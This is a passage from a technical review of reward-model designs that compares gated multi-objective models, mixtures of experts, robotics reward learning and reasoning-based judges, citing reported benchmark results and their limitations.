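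A better average probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because Safety and Reasoning improved as well. A more likely limitation is that the gate uses only coarse context. Its training data include 80,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions alongside general chat, safety and code. A gate that only recognised the topic could apply one set of weights to mathematics and another to chat, while fixed weights would have to compromise. Weighting by topic is a real interaction, but it wouldn't help with the detail example, where an expert and a child ask about the same topic.

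The fixed-weight model may also capture context, since its objective scores may already contain interactions. The 4.1 points therefore measure what the gate adds to any context those scores capture.

### How much do ratings help without a gate?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a scalar head and an objective layer together on one backbone. Unlike ArmoRM's, this backbone was free to learn. The loss is the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the scalar head and the squared error of the predicted ratings:

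$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w\cdot[f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)]\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\big(u_k\cdot f(x,y)-\text{rating}_k\big)^2\Big].$$

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets. After training, the score can be the scalar head's output or the plain mean of the objectives, and neither uses a gate. These are the RewardBench averages, without the prior sets:

| Backbone and number of comparisons | Scalar head, trained alone | Scalar head, trained jointly | Mean of objectives, trained alone | Mean of objectives, trained jointly |
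|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training improved the scalar head by 3.5 to 9.3 points. With Mistral and 40,000 comparisons, its accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Chat Hard and 12.3 on Reasoning. ArmoRM's gate also helped most in these two categories, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that context-dependent weights handle nuanced cases well. But a model without a gate can evidently make large gains in the same categories.

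The comparison isn't fully matched, because Zhang and colleagues took the scalar-head baselines from an earlier paper and also trained the joint models on 20,000 human-rated or 240,000 GPT-rated responses that weren't used to train the baselines. A smaller experiment controls for the extra responses by deriving both the comparisons and the ratings from UltraFeedback. In that experiment, joint training raised a three-billion-parameter model's scalar head from 52.9 to 56.4. This suggests the ratings contain information that the comparisons lose, but both scores are close to chance.

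The theory in the paper explains the gains without any reference to context. One theorem says that, under certain assumptions, the mean of the $K$ objective scores has a floor that rises with the scalar score $r_s$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k(x,y)\;\ge\; c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon.$$

The theorem's main assumption, that ratings and preferences are positively correlated overall, is reasonable. Its result is limited, though, because a higher floor doesn't guarantee a higher score, and the floor has little practical effect if $\varepsilon$ is large. The mean also uses the same weights for every prompt.

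A second theorem concerns estimation error. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters, and its inverse gives the approximate variance of the estimates. Ratings add information to the comparisons, so the shared backbone's parameters become more certain and the error of both heads falls. The argument is that more informative data help a model learn the same function more accurately, and it would apply even if human preferences contained no interactions.

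Zhang and colleagues also compared scores on RM-Bench pairs whose two answers share a style, where a good model should give both answers similar complexity scores. In a model trained only on ratings, the gap in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, against 0.83 for helpfulness. Joint training reduced these variances to 0.11 and 0.62. A plain mean of the scores then depends much more on content and less on noise in the style scores, even though its weights haven't changed.

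### Why the choice of fixed weights matters

Zhang and colleagues then added a gate like ArmoRM's. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, compared with 79.9 for a plain mean of the objectives with the same backbone and datasets. The prompt-dependent weights appear to add about 9 points, more than twice ArmoRM's gain.

However, equal weights are a poor baseline. Two of the five objectives are complexity and verbosity, so a plain mean rewards an answer for being long and complicated. Learned fixed weights could reduce or reverse those bonuses for every prompt and might recover much of the 9 points, but only the ArmoRM comparison included them.

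*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. The study trained a model to reason about video with a reward for format, accuracy and brevity, and proposed a method that sets the three weights separately for each group of sampled responses. It then compared the method with four fixed settings:

| Weights on format, accuracy and brevity | Benchmark score | Output length |
|---|---|---|
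| 1, 2, 0 | 62.4 | 1180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 63.2 | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 59.8 | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 57.5 | 468 |
| Set per group | 63.7 | 579 |

The adaptive method scores 3.9 points higher than equal weights but only 0.5 points higher than the best fixed setting. The stronger evidence for it is that its outputs are 38% shorter than those of the best fixed setting, and no fixed setting matches that without losing accuracy. The method's weights combine rewards during policy training and depend on groups of sampled responses as well as the task, so the result doesn't measure the value of a gate that reads the prompt. But any gate that has only beaten equal weights might likewise gain little over the best fixed weights.

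*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that changing the weights during training works better than keeping them fixed. The weight on accuracy kept growing, apparently because accuracy takes longer to learn. Changing weights over time helps with scheduling the training, which is different from giving two prompts different weights.

Well-chosen fixed weights can work quite well. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scored responses on 89 items of a behavioural rubric and fitted one constant weight per item to rankings made by a language model. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the weighted sum agreed with neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another when the rankings came from Gemma 3 12B or Qwen3 14B. Agreement was lower with GPT-OSS 20B. This agreement doesn't show that the weighted sum is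 right, since the reward models may make the same mistakes. Still, a long list of specific criteria can probably do some of what a gate does, because many criteria matter only for certain prompts and barely distinguish between responses to others.

ArmoRM's advantage looks smaller outside RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench alongside seven reward models they class as single-objective. ArmoRM averaged 67.8%, while the other models' averages ranged from 67.4% to 70.1%. On the hard part, where the better answer is the concise one, ArmoRM was right 50.1% of the time, so long answers can evidently still win in other ways despite its verbosity correction. The models differ in backbone and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, but it does show that a gated model with a high RewardBench score can still perform at chance when substance and style conflict.

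### A test in which the true reward is known

In language, nobody knows how much safety should count for a given prompt, so researchers can only compare a gate's rankings with people's choices. Robotics simulations avoid this problem because the researchers write the true reward themselves. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) simulates a robot arm that carries a block, a cup or a utensil across a table. A person's underlying preferences stay the same, but the context changes how much each feature counts. For example, distance from the stove matters only when the stove is on.

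Let $\phi$ be the distance from the stove and $c$ its heat, both scaled from 0 to 1. In the simulation, the true value of the stove feature is 1 when the stove is off. Otherwise it is

$$(\phi+1)^2+2(c-1)^2-3,$$

cut off below 0 and above 1. Moving the arm from a distance of 0.8 to the maximum then has these effects:

| Stove | Value at 0.8 | Value at 1 | Effect of moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
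| Off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half heat | 0.74 | 1 | +0.26 |
| Full heat | 0.24 | 1 | +0.76 |

The true reward is a weighted sum of three such features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call them calibrated features, and their method learns each one separately. A person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. A small network learns from the answers how the context should change that feature. Ordinary preference comparisons then set the weights in the sum, which stay the same across contexts. ArmoRM instead keeps the objective scores fixed and changes their weights with the context.

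The main baselines learned a shared representation from general preference comparisons and had to learn the effects of context from those comparisons too. With five or ten comparisons to learn a new reward, the calibrated features ranked more pairs correctly than these baselines in every setting, by 5.3 to 14.9 percentage points when one feature depended on context and by 3.9 to 9.8 when all three did. For the block with a context-dependent stove feature, accuracy after five comparisons was 80.2%, against 65.3% for the best baseline.

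The baselines also saw the context, so these numbers compare two ways of learning its effect and don't measure how much ignoring it would hurt performance. The comparison also favours the proposed method, because the true reward has the form the method assumes. The closest thing to a baseline with constant importance is in a separate study, where 12 people taught the robot their own preferences and then rated the results on a scale from 4 to 28. The original features, which ignore context, averaged 12.3, and features calibrated with 100 answers averaged 22.7. A large gap was likely, since the participants had just spent several minutes explaining how context should matter.

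This test is cleaner because the reward is known, which removes doubts about the labels and lets researchers check each part of the model. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues could compare a learned feature directly with the true one and evaluate the same arm positions at several levels of heat, which amounts to a crossed design. This showed that some learned features still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, although they should have been constant, a failure that average accuracy hides.

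Several conditions that made the experiment work don't hold for language. The robot's distances come from exact formulas, while ArmoRM's objective scores are predictions that overlap with one another. The relevant context in each simulation is two numbers out of 23, but in a prompt it may be a hint about who is asking. The simulated people also choose according to a Bradley-Terry model, which real annotators follow only roughly. The study therefore supports the general idea that targeted questions can teach a context effect from little data, but it gives much less evidence about whether a gate trained on ordinary preference comparisons will find the right effects in text.

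A gate that reads only the prompt also has to give everyone the same weights, but people can disagree about whether a context matters at all. Of the 12 real people who answered, seven wanted the arm to stay further from the stove as it got hotter, with no further conditions. The other five each had their own rule, and one of them wanted the same exclusion zone around the stove whether or not it was hot.

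## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts reward models learn different preferences?

Experts can learn different preferences, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. On general preference data, they mostly end up similar, and the gate often gives them nearly equal weights whatever the prompt. Adding terms to the training loss can make them differ. The reward model is then much easier to adapt to a new preference, but not reliably more accurate before it is adapted.

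### How experts learn from comparisons alone

ArmoRM's heads learn from ratings that name an objective. A mixture of experts gets only comparisons, so nothing tells an expert what to specialise in. The usual design puts several linear heads and a small gate on a frozen backbone and minimises

$$L = -\log \sum_k g_k(x)\, p_k, \qquad p_k = \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that expert $k$ gives to the choice the annotator made. The loss averages the experts' probabilities, not their scores, and that is what allows the experts to differ. If $d_k$ is expert $k$'s score gap, a comparison pushes the expert towards the recorded choice with strength

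$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k} = \frac{g_k\, p_k (1-p_k)}{\sum_j g_j\, p_j}.$$

For a single head the push is $1-p$, which is largest when the head gives the recorded choice a probability near zero. For an expert in a mixture, the numerator is largest when the expert gives the recorded choice a probability of 50%, and it shrinks as that probability falls towards zero. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and A gives the recorded choice a probability of 95% while B gives it 5%. The push on B is about 0.05, compared with 0.95 for a single head that gave the same probability as B. B can therefore keep favouring the other response while A fits the label. The gate shifts weight towards A on similar prompts, because A contributed 95% of the averaged probability with half the weight.

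The loss doesn't require the experts to learn different preferences, though. Five identical experts are equivalent to one head, so if one head fits the data well, making the experts differ would reduce the loss only a little.

### Conflicting labels do separate the experts

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to extract several preferences from ordinary comparisons. The method is motivated by a theorem that if annotators belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no choice of reward function can remove.

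The theorem alone gives no reason to prefer a mixture. Its proof relies only on the model giving one probability per pair, so the same bound applies to a mixture until it gets some information about who is judging. For example, if one group chooses a response 90% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 30% of the time, the pooled rate is 60%. A single head can predict 60% with a score gap of 0.41. A mixture with one perfect expert per group also predicts 60%, because it has no information about which group the annotator belongs to. Both have an expected loss of 0.67, against 0.47 for a predictor given the annotator's group.

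The experiments are more informative. Shen and colleagues trained ten heads on comparisons from RPR, the dataset whose labels reverse with the stated criterion. Each head's accuracy depends heavily on which quality the user wants:

| | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Scientific rigour | Creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 47.2% | 42.3% | 33.3% | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| Head 4 | 100.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
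| Head 8 | 28.3% | 31.0% | 21.4% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Head 9 | 92.5% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 45.8% | 94.1% |
| All ten heads, refitted gate | 91.7% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 91.1% |

Heads 4 and 8 have nearly opposite preferences, so experts can learn different preferences when the labels conflict. But the ten heads have far fewer than ten distinct preferences. Three favour clarity and accuracy over creativity, six do the reverse, and head 9 falls in between.

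During the main training, the gate in MiCRo has little opportunity to learn which of these heads suits which prompt. To stop one head from dominating, Shen and colleagues add a term that rewards weighting the heads equally on each individual prompt, which discourages the gate from varying the weights with context.

They therefore refit the gate in a second stage, using 50 comparisons per attribute with the criterion added to the prompt. For each comparison, the gate's target weight for head $k$ is proportional to

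$$g_k\, p_k^{1/\tau},$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.001 or less. The exponent is then at least 1,000. If one head gave the recorded choice 62% and another gave it 60%, the first gets more than $10^{14}$ times the second's target weight, assuming they started out equal. In effect, the procedure finds the head that best predicted each choice and trains the gate to pick that head from the prompt.

Across nine attributes, the refitted mixture got 82.2% of RPR pairs right, compared with 65.9% for the single head. Most of this gap comes from a poor baseline, because the single head was trained on conflicting labels, which biased it towards one side. When all the models were trained instead on preference-700K, a large public collection of comparisons, the single head reached 80.0%, a mixture with fixed weights 79.0% and MiCRo 81.1%. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, MiCRo's lead over the single head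 was larger, at 3.8 points.

The heads also contain useful information that the refitted gate misses. When Shen and colleagues used 16 labelled test comparisons per attribute to choose weights for the same heads, accuracy on RPR rose to 89.7%. The comparison isn't fair, because this method uses test labels and is told which attribute it is handling. Still, the result suggests that the hard part is choosing the right head for a prompt, and 50 examples per attribute don't train the gate to do that very well.

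### Does the gate explain the gain in accuracy?

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (June 2026) has the cleanest test of learned experts, because its mixtures differ only in their training objective. In its Reddit comparison, on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a conventional mixture of five experts beat a single head by about 2 points, while the gate's weights stayed almost constant across prompts. The gate's average entropy was 0.996, where 1 means equal weights on every prompt. A gate that gave one expert 24% of the weight and the other four 19% each would have about the same entropy.

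With a gate this flat, a mixture of linear experts behaves almost like a single head, so weighting by context is a poor explanation for the gain. Both models had the same training configuration; this inference would be weaker if the single head had been trained less. The remaining differences are the loss, the random noise added to the gate during training, and how five separately initialized heads converge.

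Chance is also hard to rule out, since the test set has only 1,497 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points. An ablation with 27 combinations of extra loss terms, each trained once, suggests that gating adds nothing on this dataset. Grouping the runs by how their gates and experts behaved gives these averages:

| Gate | Experts | Runs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
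| Equal weights on every prompt | Moderately similar to nearly unrelated | 6 | 71.4% |
| Always the same expert | Irrelevant, since only one counts | 6 | 70.8% |
| Changes with the prompt | Similar (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78) | 4 | 71.1% |
| Changes with the prompt | Nearly unrelated (correlations up to 0.07) | 6 | 68.3% |

The runs that always used one expert are single heads in all but name, and their average matches the single head's accuracy. The runs with equal weights did slightly better without any help from the prompt. Only the last group has both ingredients of context-dependent weighting, a gate that changes and experts that differ, and it did worst. (The other five runs had gates that were almost constant and scored between 70% and 71.1%.)

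The conventional mixture's advantage isn't consistent across datasets either:

| Training data and backbone | Single head | Conventional mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, 3B | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| preference-700K, 3B | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| preference-700K, 8B | 82.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| LMArena votes, 3B | 64.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

On the LMArena votes, both mixtures scored about 4 points lower than a single head. A linear mixture can match a single head if all its experts are identical, so the gap must come from training rather than from a limit on what the mixture can represent.

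Outside reward modelling, the gates in mixture-of-experts language models can also hardly respond to the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one small group of experts takes most of the gate's weight in every domain. The weights are far from equal, but they depend less on the domain than researchers had assumed.

### Forcing the experts apart

The sparse mixture has the same architecture as the conventional one, with three terms added to the loss:

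$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(g(x))\big] \;-\; \lambda_2\, H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)]\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\, \overline{\operatorname{corr}(d_i,d_j)^2}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first term concentrates the gate's weight on a few experts for each prompt. The second spreads the prompts across all the experts, because the first term alone would let the gate choose the same expert every time. The third penalises correlation between the score gaps of different experts, averaged over pairs of experts.

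To check whether the experts had specialised, the researchers sorted the Reddit prompts into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. The models never received these labels. The researchers measured each expert's purity, the share of its 50 most strongly routed prompts that belong to its main category.

| | Conventional mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
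| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Expert's advantage in its own category | −0.4 points | 0.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

Only the sparse mixture's experts covered all four categories. About 41% of the test prompts are academic, so an expert labeled "academic" would have a purity of about 41% even if it received prompts at random. The other two models' purity is therefore less impressive than it looks.

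Experts can specialise by topic and still learn the same preferences. An expert on cooking and an expert on law might both give high scores to clear, correct answers. The cooking expert's results are some evidence of a real difference, since it chose the better reply 68.4% of the time on cooking questions and only 46.3% on fiction. But the loss explicitly rewards disagreement between experts, so their disagreement is weak evidence that Reddit users want such different things on different topics.

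The sparse mixture's loss of accuracy seems to come mainly from the gate. In the run with results by category, the mixture's accuracy was 7.1 points below the single head's on academic questions and 4.4 points below on professional ones. The expert that mostly handled fiction was also the most accurate on academic and professional answers, but the gate gave it only about a quarter of the weight on those questions. Dividing the data by topic probably also leaves each expert with fewer examples to learn from.

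With 20 experts and preference-700K, the divisions are finer, though several experts overlap. Three handle harmful or illegal requests, and the gate's weights for two of these have a correlation of 0.96. A language model described another expert's prompts as competitive mathematics problems, and that expert was 32 points more accurate on them than the average expert. However, the other experts were under little training pressure to learn mathematics. A single head, which has to judge every topic, came within 0.3 points of the sparse mixture overall.

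### Changing the weights after training

Interventions on the gate are better evidence that the experts prefer different responses. In one experiment, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* trained mixtures of ten experts on RPR with the desired attribute stated in the prompt. At test time, it removed that statement and raised the weight of the expert whose top prompts most often asked for the attribute. It then counted how many pairs the model got right that it had got wrong without this expert.

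With the full weight on the chosen expert, the sparse mixture corrected more than 60% of those errors. Averaged over weights from 0.25 to 1, it corrected 4.2 percentage points more than the strongest baseline, and it introduced few new errors. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen sparse expert also changed many verdicts, as expected if the experts disagree, but choosing the expert by its attribute worked better. So the attribute associated with an expert's prompts gives some indication of which responses the expert favours.

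Refitting the gate is a harder test because the new preference doesn't have to match any single expert. The researchers took mixtures of 20 experts trained on preference-700K, froze the experts, and refitted the gate on 50 RPR examples for each of seven attributes, using MiCRo's procedure:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 45.15% | not refitted | – |
| ArmoRM | 42.24% | 42.87% | 0.63 |
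| Ensemble of 20 reward models | 43.52% | 49.50% | 5.98 |
| Conventional mixture | 43.90% | 53.47% | 9.57 |
| Sparse mixture | 46.29% | 72.10% | 25.81 |

The conventional and sparse mixtures share an architecture, training data and a refitting method, so extra parameters can't explain why the sparse one gained 16 points more. Its experts must contain distinctions that the gate can recombine. On humour, for example, both mixtures started at 29.8%, but the sparse one rose to 80.6% and the conventional one to 36.5%. Even with five examples, the sparse mixture gained about 14 points on average.

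The "before" column is better evidence of whether these models capture interactions by default. The sparse mixture started only about 1 point above the single head, so its specialised experts gave it almost no advantage on these attributes until someone supplied labelled examples. The gate was also refitted separately for each attribute. When it was refitted for humour, every example was about humour, so it didn't have to recognise from a prompt that the user wanted humour. One fixed set of weights per attribute might have done as well, but the study didn't test this with the sparse experts.

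Without refitting, ArmoRM scored about 42% here but 84.0% in Shen and colleagues' test on RPR. On humour, it scored 14.3% here and 94.6% in their test. The most likely explanation is that Shen and colleagues put the user's criterion in the prompt, where the backbone could use it, and the later study left it out. If so, refitting the gate on examples mainly helps when the prompt doesn't state the criterion.

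It is less clear why refitting did so little for ArmoRM. Accuracy didn't change on five of the seven attributes, so the procedure may have failed to change ArmoRM's much larger gate. Or most of its objectives may favour the same response, in which case no set of non-negative weights could reverse the ranking. The result is poor evidence that learned experts are generally better than named objectives.

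The sparse mixture's advantage also varies with the backbone and data. With an eight-billion-parameter backbone, it reached 80.2% after refitting, while the conventional mixture reached 65.9%. When trained on LMArena data, the two scored almost the same, at 79.2% and 78.7%, and the ensemble, which has no gate, scored slightly higher at 80.0%. Conventional experts are evidently sometimes different enough to recombine.

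### How an expert judges the responses

Because gate weights don't reveal how an expert judges responses, *Beyond Routing Weights* (August 2026) ranks comparisons by an expert's contribution to the final score gap:

$$c_k = g_k(x)\,\big|r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big|.$$

This "contribution contrast" is large only if the expert has substantial weight and distinguishes the two responses. The study also applies the sparsity, balance and diversity terms to these contributions instead of to the gate's weights.

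A language model then describes what each expert's top ten comparisons have in common. On Reddit data, one expert seems to favour legal answers that cite statutes and list steps to take. Another scores concise, authoritative advice above personal anecdotes, while a third favours advice based on experience. These descriptions are much closer to preferences than "asks about cooking" is, and the legal expert seems to capture an interaction between prompt and response. But the descriptions are only summaries, and on new examples the correlation between an expert's contribution and a language model's judgment of whether the description applied averaged 0.42. The study also didn't test whether the ranking of the same answers reversed between a legal question and a non-legal one.

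In the study's main comparison, which used 20 experts, removing one changed the following shares of decisions on that expert's own top examples:

| Training data | Sparse mixture | Terms applied to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| preference-700K | 0.64% | 1.29% |
| Reddit | 2.18% | 7.23% |

With a different backbone, the figures for Reddit were 9.70% and 7.86%. Most decisions therefore stay the same when the expert that seemed most relevant to them is removed. A plausible reason is that some experts are redundant, since three experts in the model for preference-700K have the same description, "exact adherence to output-format constraints". An expert can also agree with the others on easy comparisons even if its preferences differ elsewhere.

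The number of experts makes a large difference. Removing one expert changed 26.7% of these decisions in a sparse Reddit mixture with five experts, but only 1.3% in a mixture with 20. Experts in the smaller mixture were also 5.1 points more accurate on their own top examples than the mixture's other experts were, but the larger mixture showed no such advantage. Without any of the extra loss terms, removing an expert changed only 0.02% of decisions because the experts had learned nearly identical scores.

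### Do other mixtures control for size?

Some mixtures improve on an ordinary reward model even after the gate is removed. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) create experts inside the backbone by copying its feed-forward layers. One expert is always active, and a gate chooses among seven others for each token. After training, they average the experts' parameters into a single set of layers, which leaves a reward model of ordinary size with no gate.

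The merged model was more accurate than an ordinary one in every comparison, across three small backbones. With a 1.1-billion-parameter backbone, for instance, accuracy on a helpfulness test rose from 44.6% to 57.6%. Neither gating nor a larger model at scoring time can explain this. Averaging the parameters of several trained experts may have reduced their individual errors. But several of the ordinary models scored below 50%, so some of the gain may only be due to their poor training.

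Bohne and colleagues didn't control for size when they compared mixtures of GPT-2 policies with a single policy. A policy with three output heads, trained on preferences about sentiment, informativeness and grammar, wrote reviews that scored 0.654 for sentiment, against 0.610 for the single policy. Weighting the three heads equally still gave 0.646, so most of the gain didn't depend on learned weights. Using three complete copies of the model raised the grammar score from 0.241 to 0.465, but the extra parameters could easily explain that.

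In Bohne and colleagues' other experiment, a gate chose between heads for film and book reviews. The mixture scored higher than the single policy on both, but they had first trained the gate with labels for the type of review each prompt came from. They didn't report a version with constant weights for this task, so the benefit could come from the second head, the labels or the gate.

*PrefMoE* learns rewards for robots from comparisons of their movements. With one expert it is identical to an earlier model, so comparing the one-expert and four-expert versions is unusually clean, except that the four-expert version is larger because each expert is a separate attention module. On simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained on the four-expert version's rewards scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the one-expert version. The study does not include a one-expert model with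 as many parameters as the four-expert version.

A more revealing experiment varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, the two versions performed about equally well, but with 100, the mixture did much better. Extra parameters alone would probably have helped in both cases, so the result fits the idea that the experts learn different people's preferences.

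Another experiment in the study weakens that interpretation. When the researchers flipped an additional 30% of the labels at random, the mixture's lead grew from about 7 points to about 17. Random errors don't reflect anyone's preferences, so the mixture must also be more robust to noise, and labels from 100 annotators are likely to be noisier than labels from 10. The gate also can't distinguish between annotators, because its input is the robot's movement, not the annotator's identity. If two people disagree about the same pair, the model predicts the same preference for both.

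## How do reward models that reason before scoring reach a score?

Reward models that reason before scoring turn their written reasoning into a score in several ways. In all of them, a conclusion in the reasoning can change how another feature of the response affects the score. But the score also depends directly on the response, so the model may compute a verdict before it writes anything and then generate reasoning to support it.

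### From text to a number

With $z$ for the trace, these are the main ways to compute a score:

| What the model produces | Score |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No", without a trace | $P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$ |
| A trace, then "Yes" or "No" | $P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, z)$, averaged over several traces |
| A trace, then the better of two responses | $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability of preferring $y$ to a reference response |
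| A trace that ends in a written mark | the mark, which a program extracts from the text |
| A trace, then probabilities $q$ for each possible mark $s$ | $\sum_s s\, q(s \mid x, y, z)$ |
| A critique, then a scalar head | $w \cdot f(x, y, z)$ |

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, asked a language model whether a solution was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Without a trace, this is close to a scalar head under another name. The output layer of a language model has a list of weights $u$ for every word, so

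$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{No} \mid x,y)} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot f(x,y),$$

and the bracket is a single list of weights. The real change is that the model can write before it answers. By default, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 32 traces per solution and averaged the probabilities. In one of their examples, a solution to a word problem about streaming subscriptions overlooks the word "each". An ordinary verifier scored it 0.999, while the reasoning model recalculated the price, found the mistake and scored it 0.0015. That is better error detection, which the confidence example needs but which isn't itself an interaction.

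In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) gave the model two responses and had it name the better one. Policy training needs a score for each response, so they suggest comparing each new response with a fixed reference and using its log-odds of winning as the score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the new response's score minus the reference's.

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) keeps the scalar head but has it read a critique that the model writes first. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies this design to models that handle images and text, and trains it with the sum of two losses, one for writing the critique and one for scoring. During training the head reads a reference critique, but in use it reads the model's own critique, which may be worse.

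*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging responses to the request, then a critique, then a score for each response. It can repeat this several times and combine the results by voting, and adding a separate "meta" reward model works better than voting alone. Because the principles depend on the request, they can work like a gate that isn't limited to a fixed list of objectives.

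### Confidence and correctness in a trace

Suppose a reward model has to judge a confident response to a factual question. In a useful reasoning trace, the model would work out the answer independently, conclude whether the response is right, and then decide whether the confident tone counts for or against it. The model can account for the interaction between correctness and tone at this last step, because its conclusion about correctness is now part of the text it reads.

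How much of the interaction enters depends on how often that conclusion is right. Let $q$ be the share of traces that judge correctness accurately, and suppose it is the same for all four answers in the confidence table. A trace that concludes "right" adds 2 points for confidence, and one that concludes "wrong" subtracts 3. Averaged over many traces, the effect of confidence is

$$2q - 3(1-q) = 5q - 3 \ \text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad 2(1-q) - 3q = 2 - 5q \ \text{ for a wrong one}.$$

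The interaction is the difference, $10q - 5$.

| Traces that judge correctness accurately | Effect of confidence, correct answer | Effect of confidence, wrong answer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +2 | −3 | 5 |
| 80% | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

At 50% the interaction disappears, even though every trace applies the right rule about confidence. A confident tone may also make errors harder to detect. If the model detects 90% of hedged errors but only 40% of confident ones, the hedged wrong answer gets a score of 0.1 on average and the confident wrong answer 0.6, so the original bias returns.

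The alternative is that the backbone already favours the confident answer after reading it, and the model then writes that the answer is "clear and authoritative". In that case,

$$P(\text{verdict} \mid x, y, z) \approx P(\text{verdict} \mid x, y),$$

and the model ranks responses just as it would without a trace. It keeps any interactions that the backbone already computes, but the text adds none. Even a sensible trace doesn't rule this out, since a sentence about misleading confidence could be the cause of a low score or a justification for it.

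In an example from Mahan and colleagues, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One reply names two and the other names three. An untrained judge compared the replies under headings such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, repeatedly cited the longer list's extra detail, and chose it. After training, the judge wrote that the shorter reply lacked depth but that the user had asked for two species, and chose the shorter one. The trained judge's reasoning has the form of a prompt-response interaction, because the request makes the extra detail a fault. But a single transcript can't show whether writing that reasoning changed the verdict.

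### What training rewards

Preference datasets contain verdicts but rarely reasoning, so developers have to obtain reasoning traces separately. One option is to give a language model the correct verdict and ask for a justification. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on such traces, and it did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They suspect that the traces differed too much from what the judge would have written itself. These traces also justify a verdict fixed in advance, though a judge trained on them might still learn to reason from the responses to a verdict.

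Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues instead gave the model that wrote the traces a reference solution, which makes errors easier to find. They then kept only the traces that ended in the right verdict. This filter is weak by itself because a random guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time.

Many of the systems that followed in 2025 used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own traces and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RM-R1* (2025) first trains the model on high-quality reasoning traces and then uses reinforcement learning. The model sorts requests by task type and writes rubrics before judging. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for length.

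A common algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of traces for the same comparison and calculates an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If six of eight traces reach the right verdict, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. Training then raises the probability of every word in the six correct traces and lowers it for every word in the other two. If all eight reach the same verdict, the example provides no training signal, and *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) skips it.

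This reward depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess earns as much as careful reasoning. Over many comparisons, though, the right rule earns more. In the earlier example, where 80% of the comparisons involve correct answers, a judge that always chooses the confident version would match the annotators' choices 71% of the time. One that detects every error and switches to the hedged version in those cases would match them 89% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore favors learning the interaction, provided that the labels reflect it and the model can find the errors. If annotators reward confidence regardless of correctness, the same training will teach the model to argue for confident answers.

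Chen and colleagues also try to select better traces. Among the traces that reach the right verdict, they keep the one with the highest product of two averages: the probability the model gave to each word of the trace, and the probability it gave to each word of the verdict after that trace. This favours direct reasoning over wandering reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning affected the verdict. If the model already gave the verdict a high probability before the trace, the second average would be high after almost any trace.

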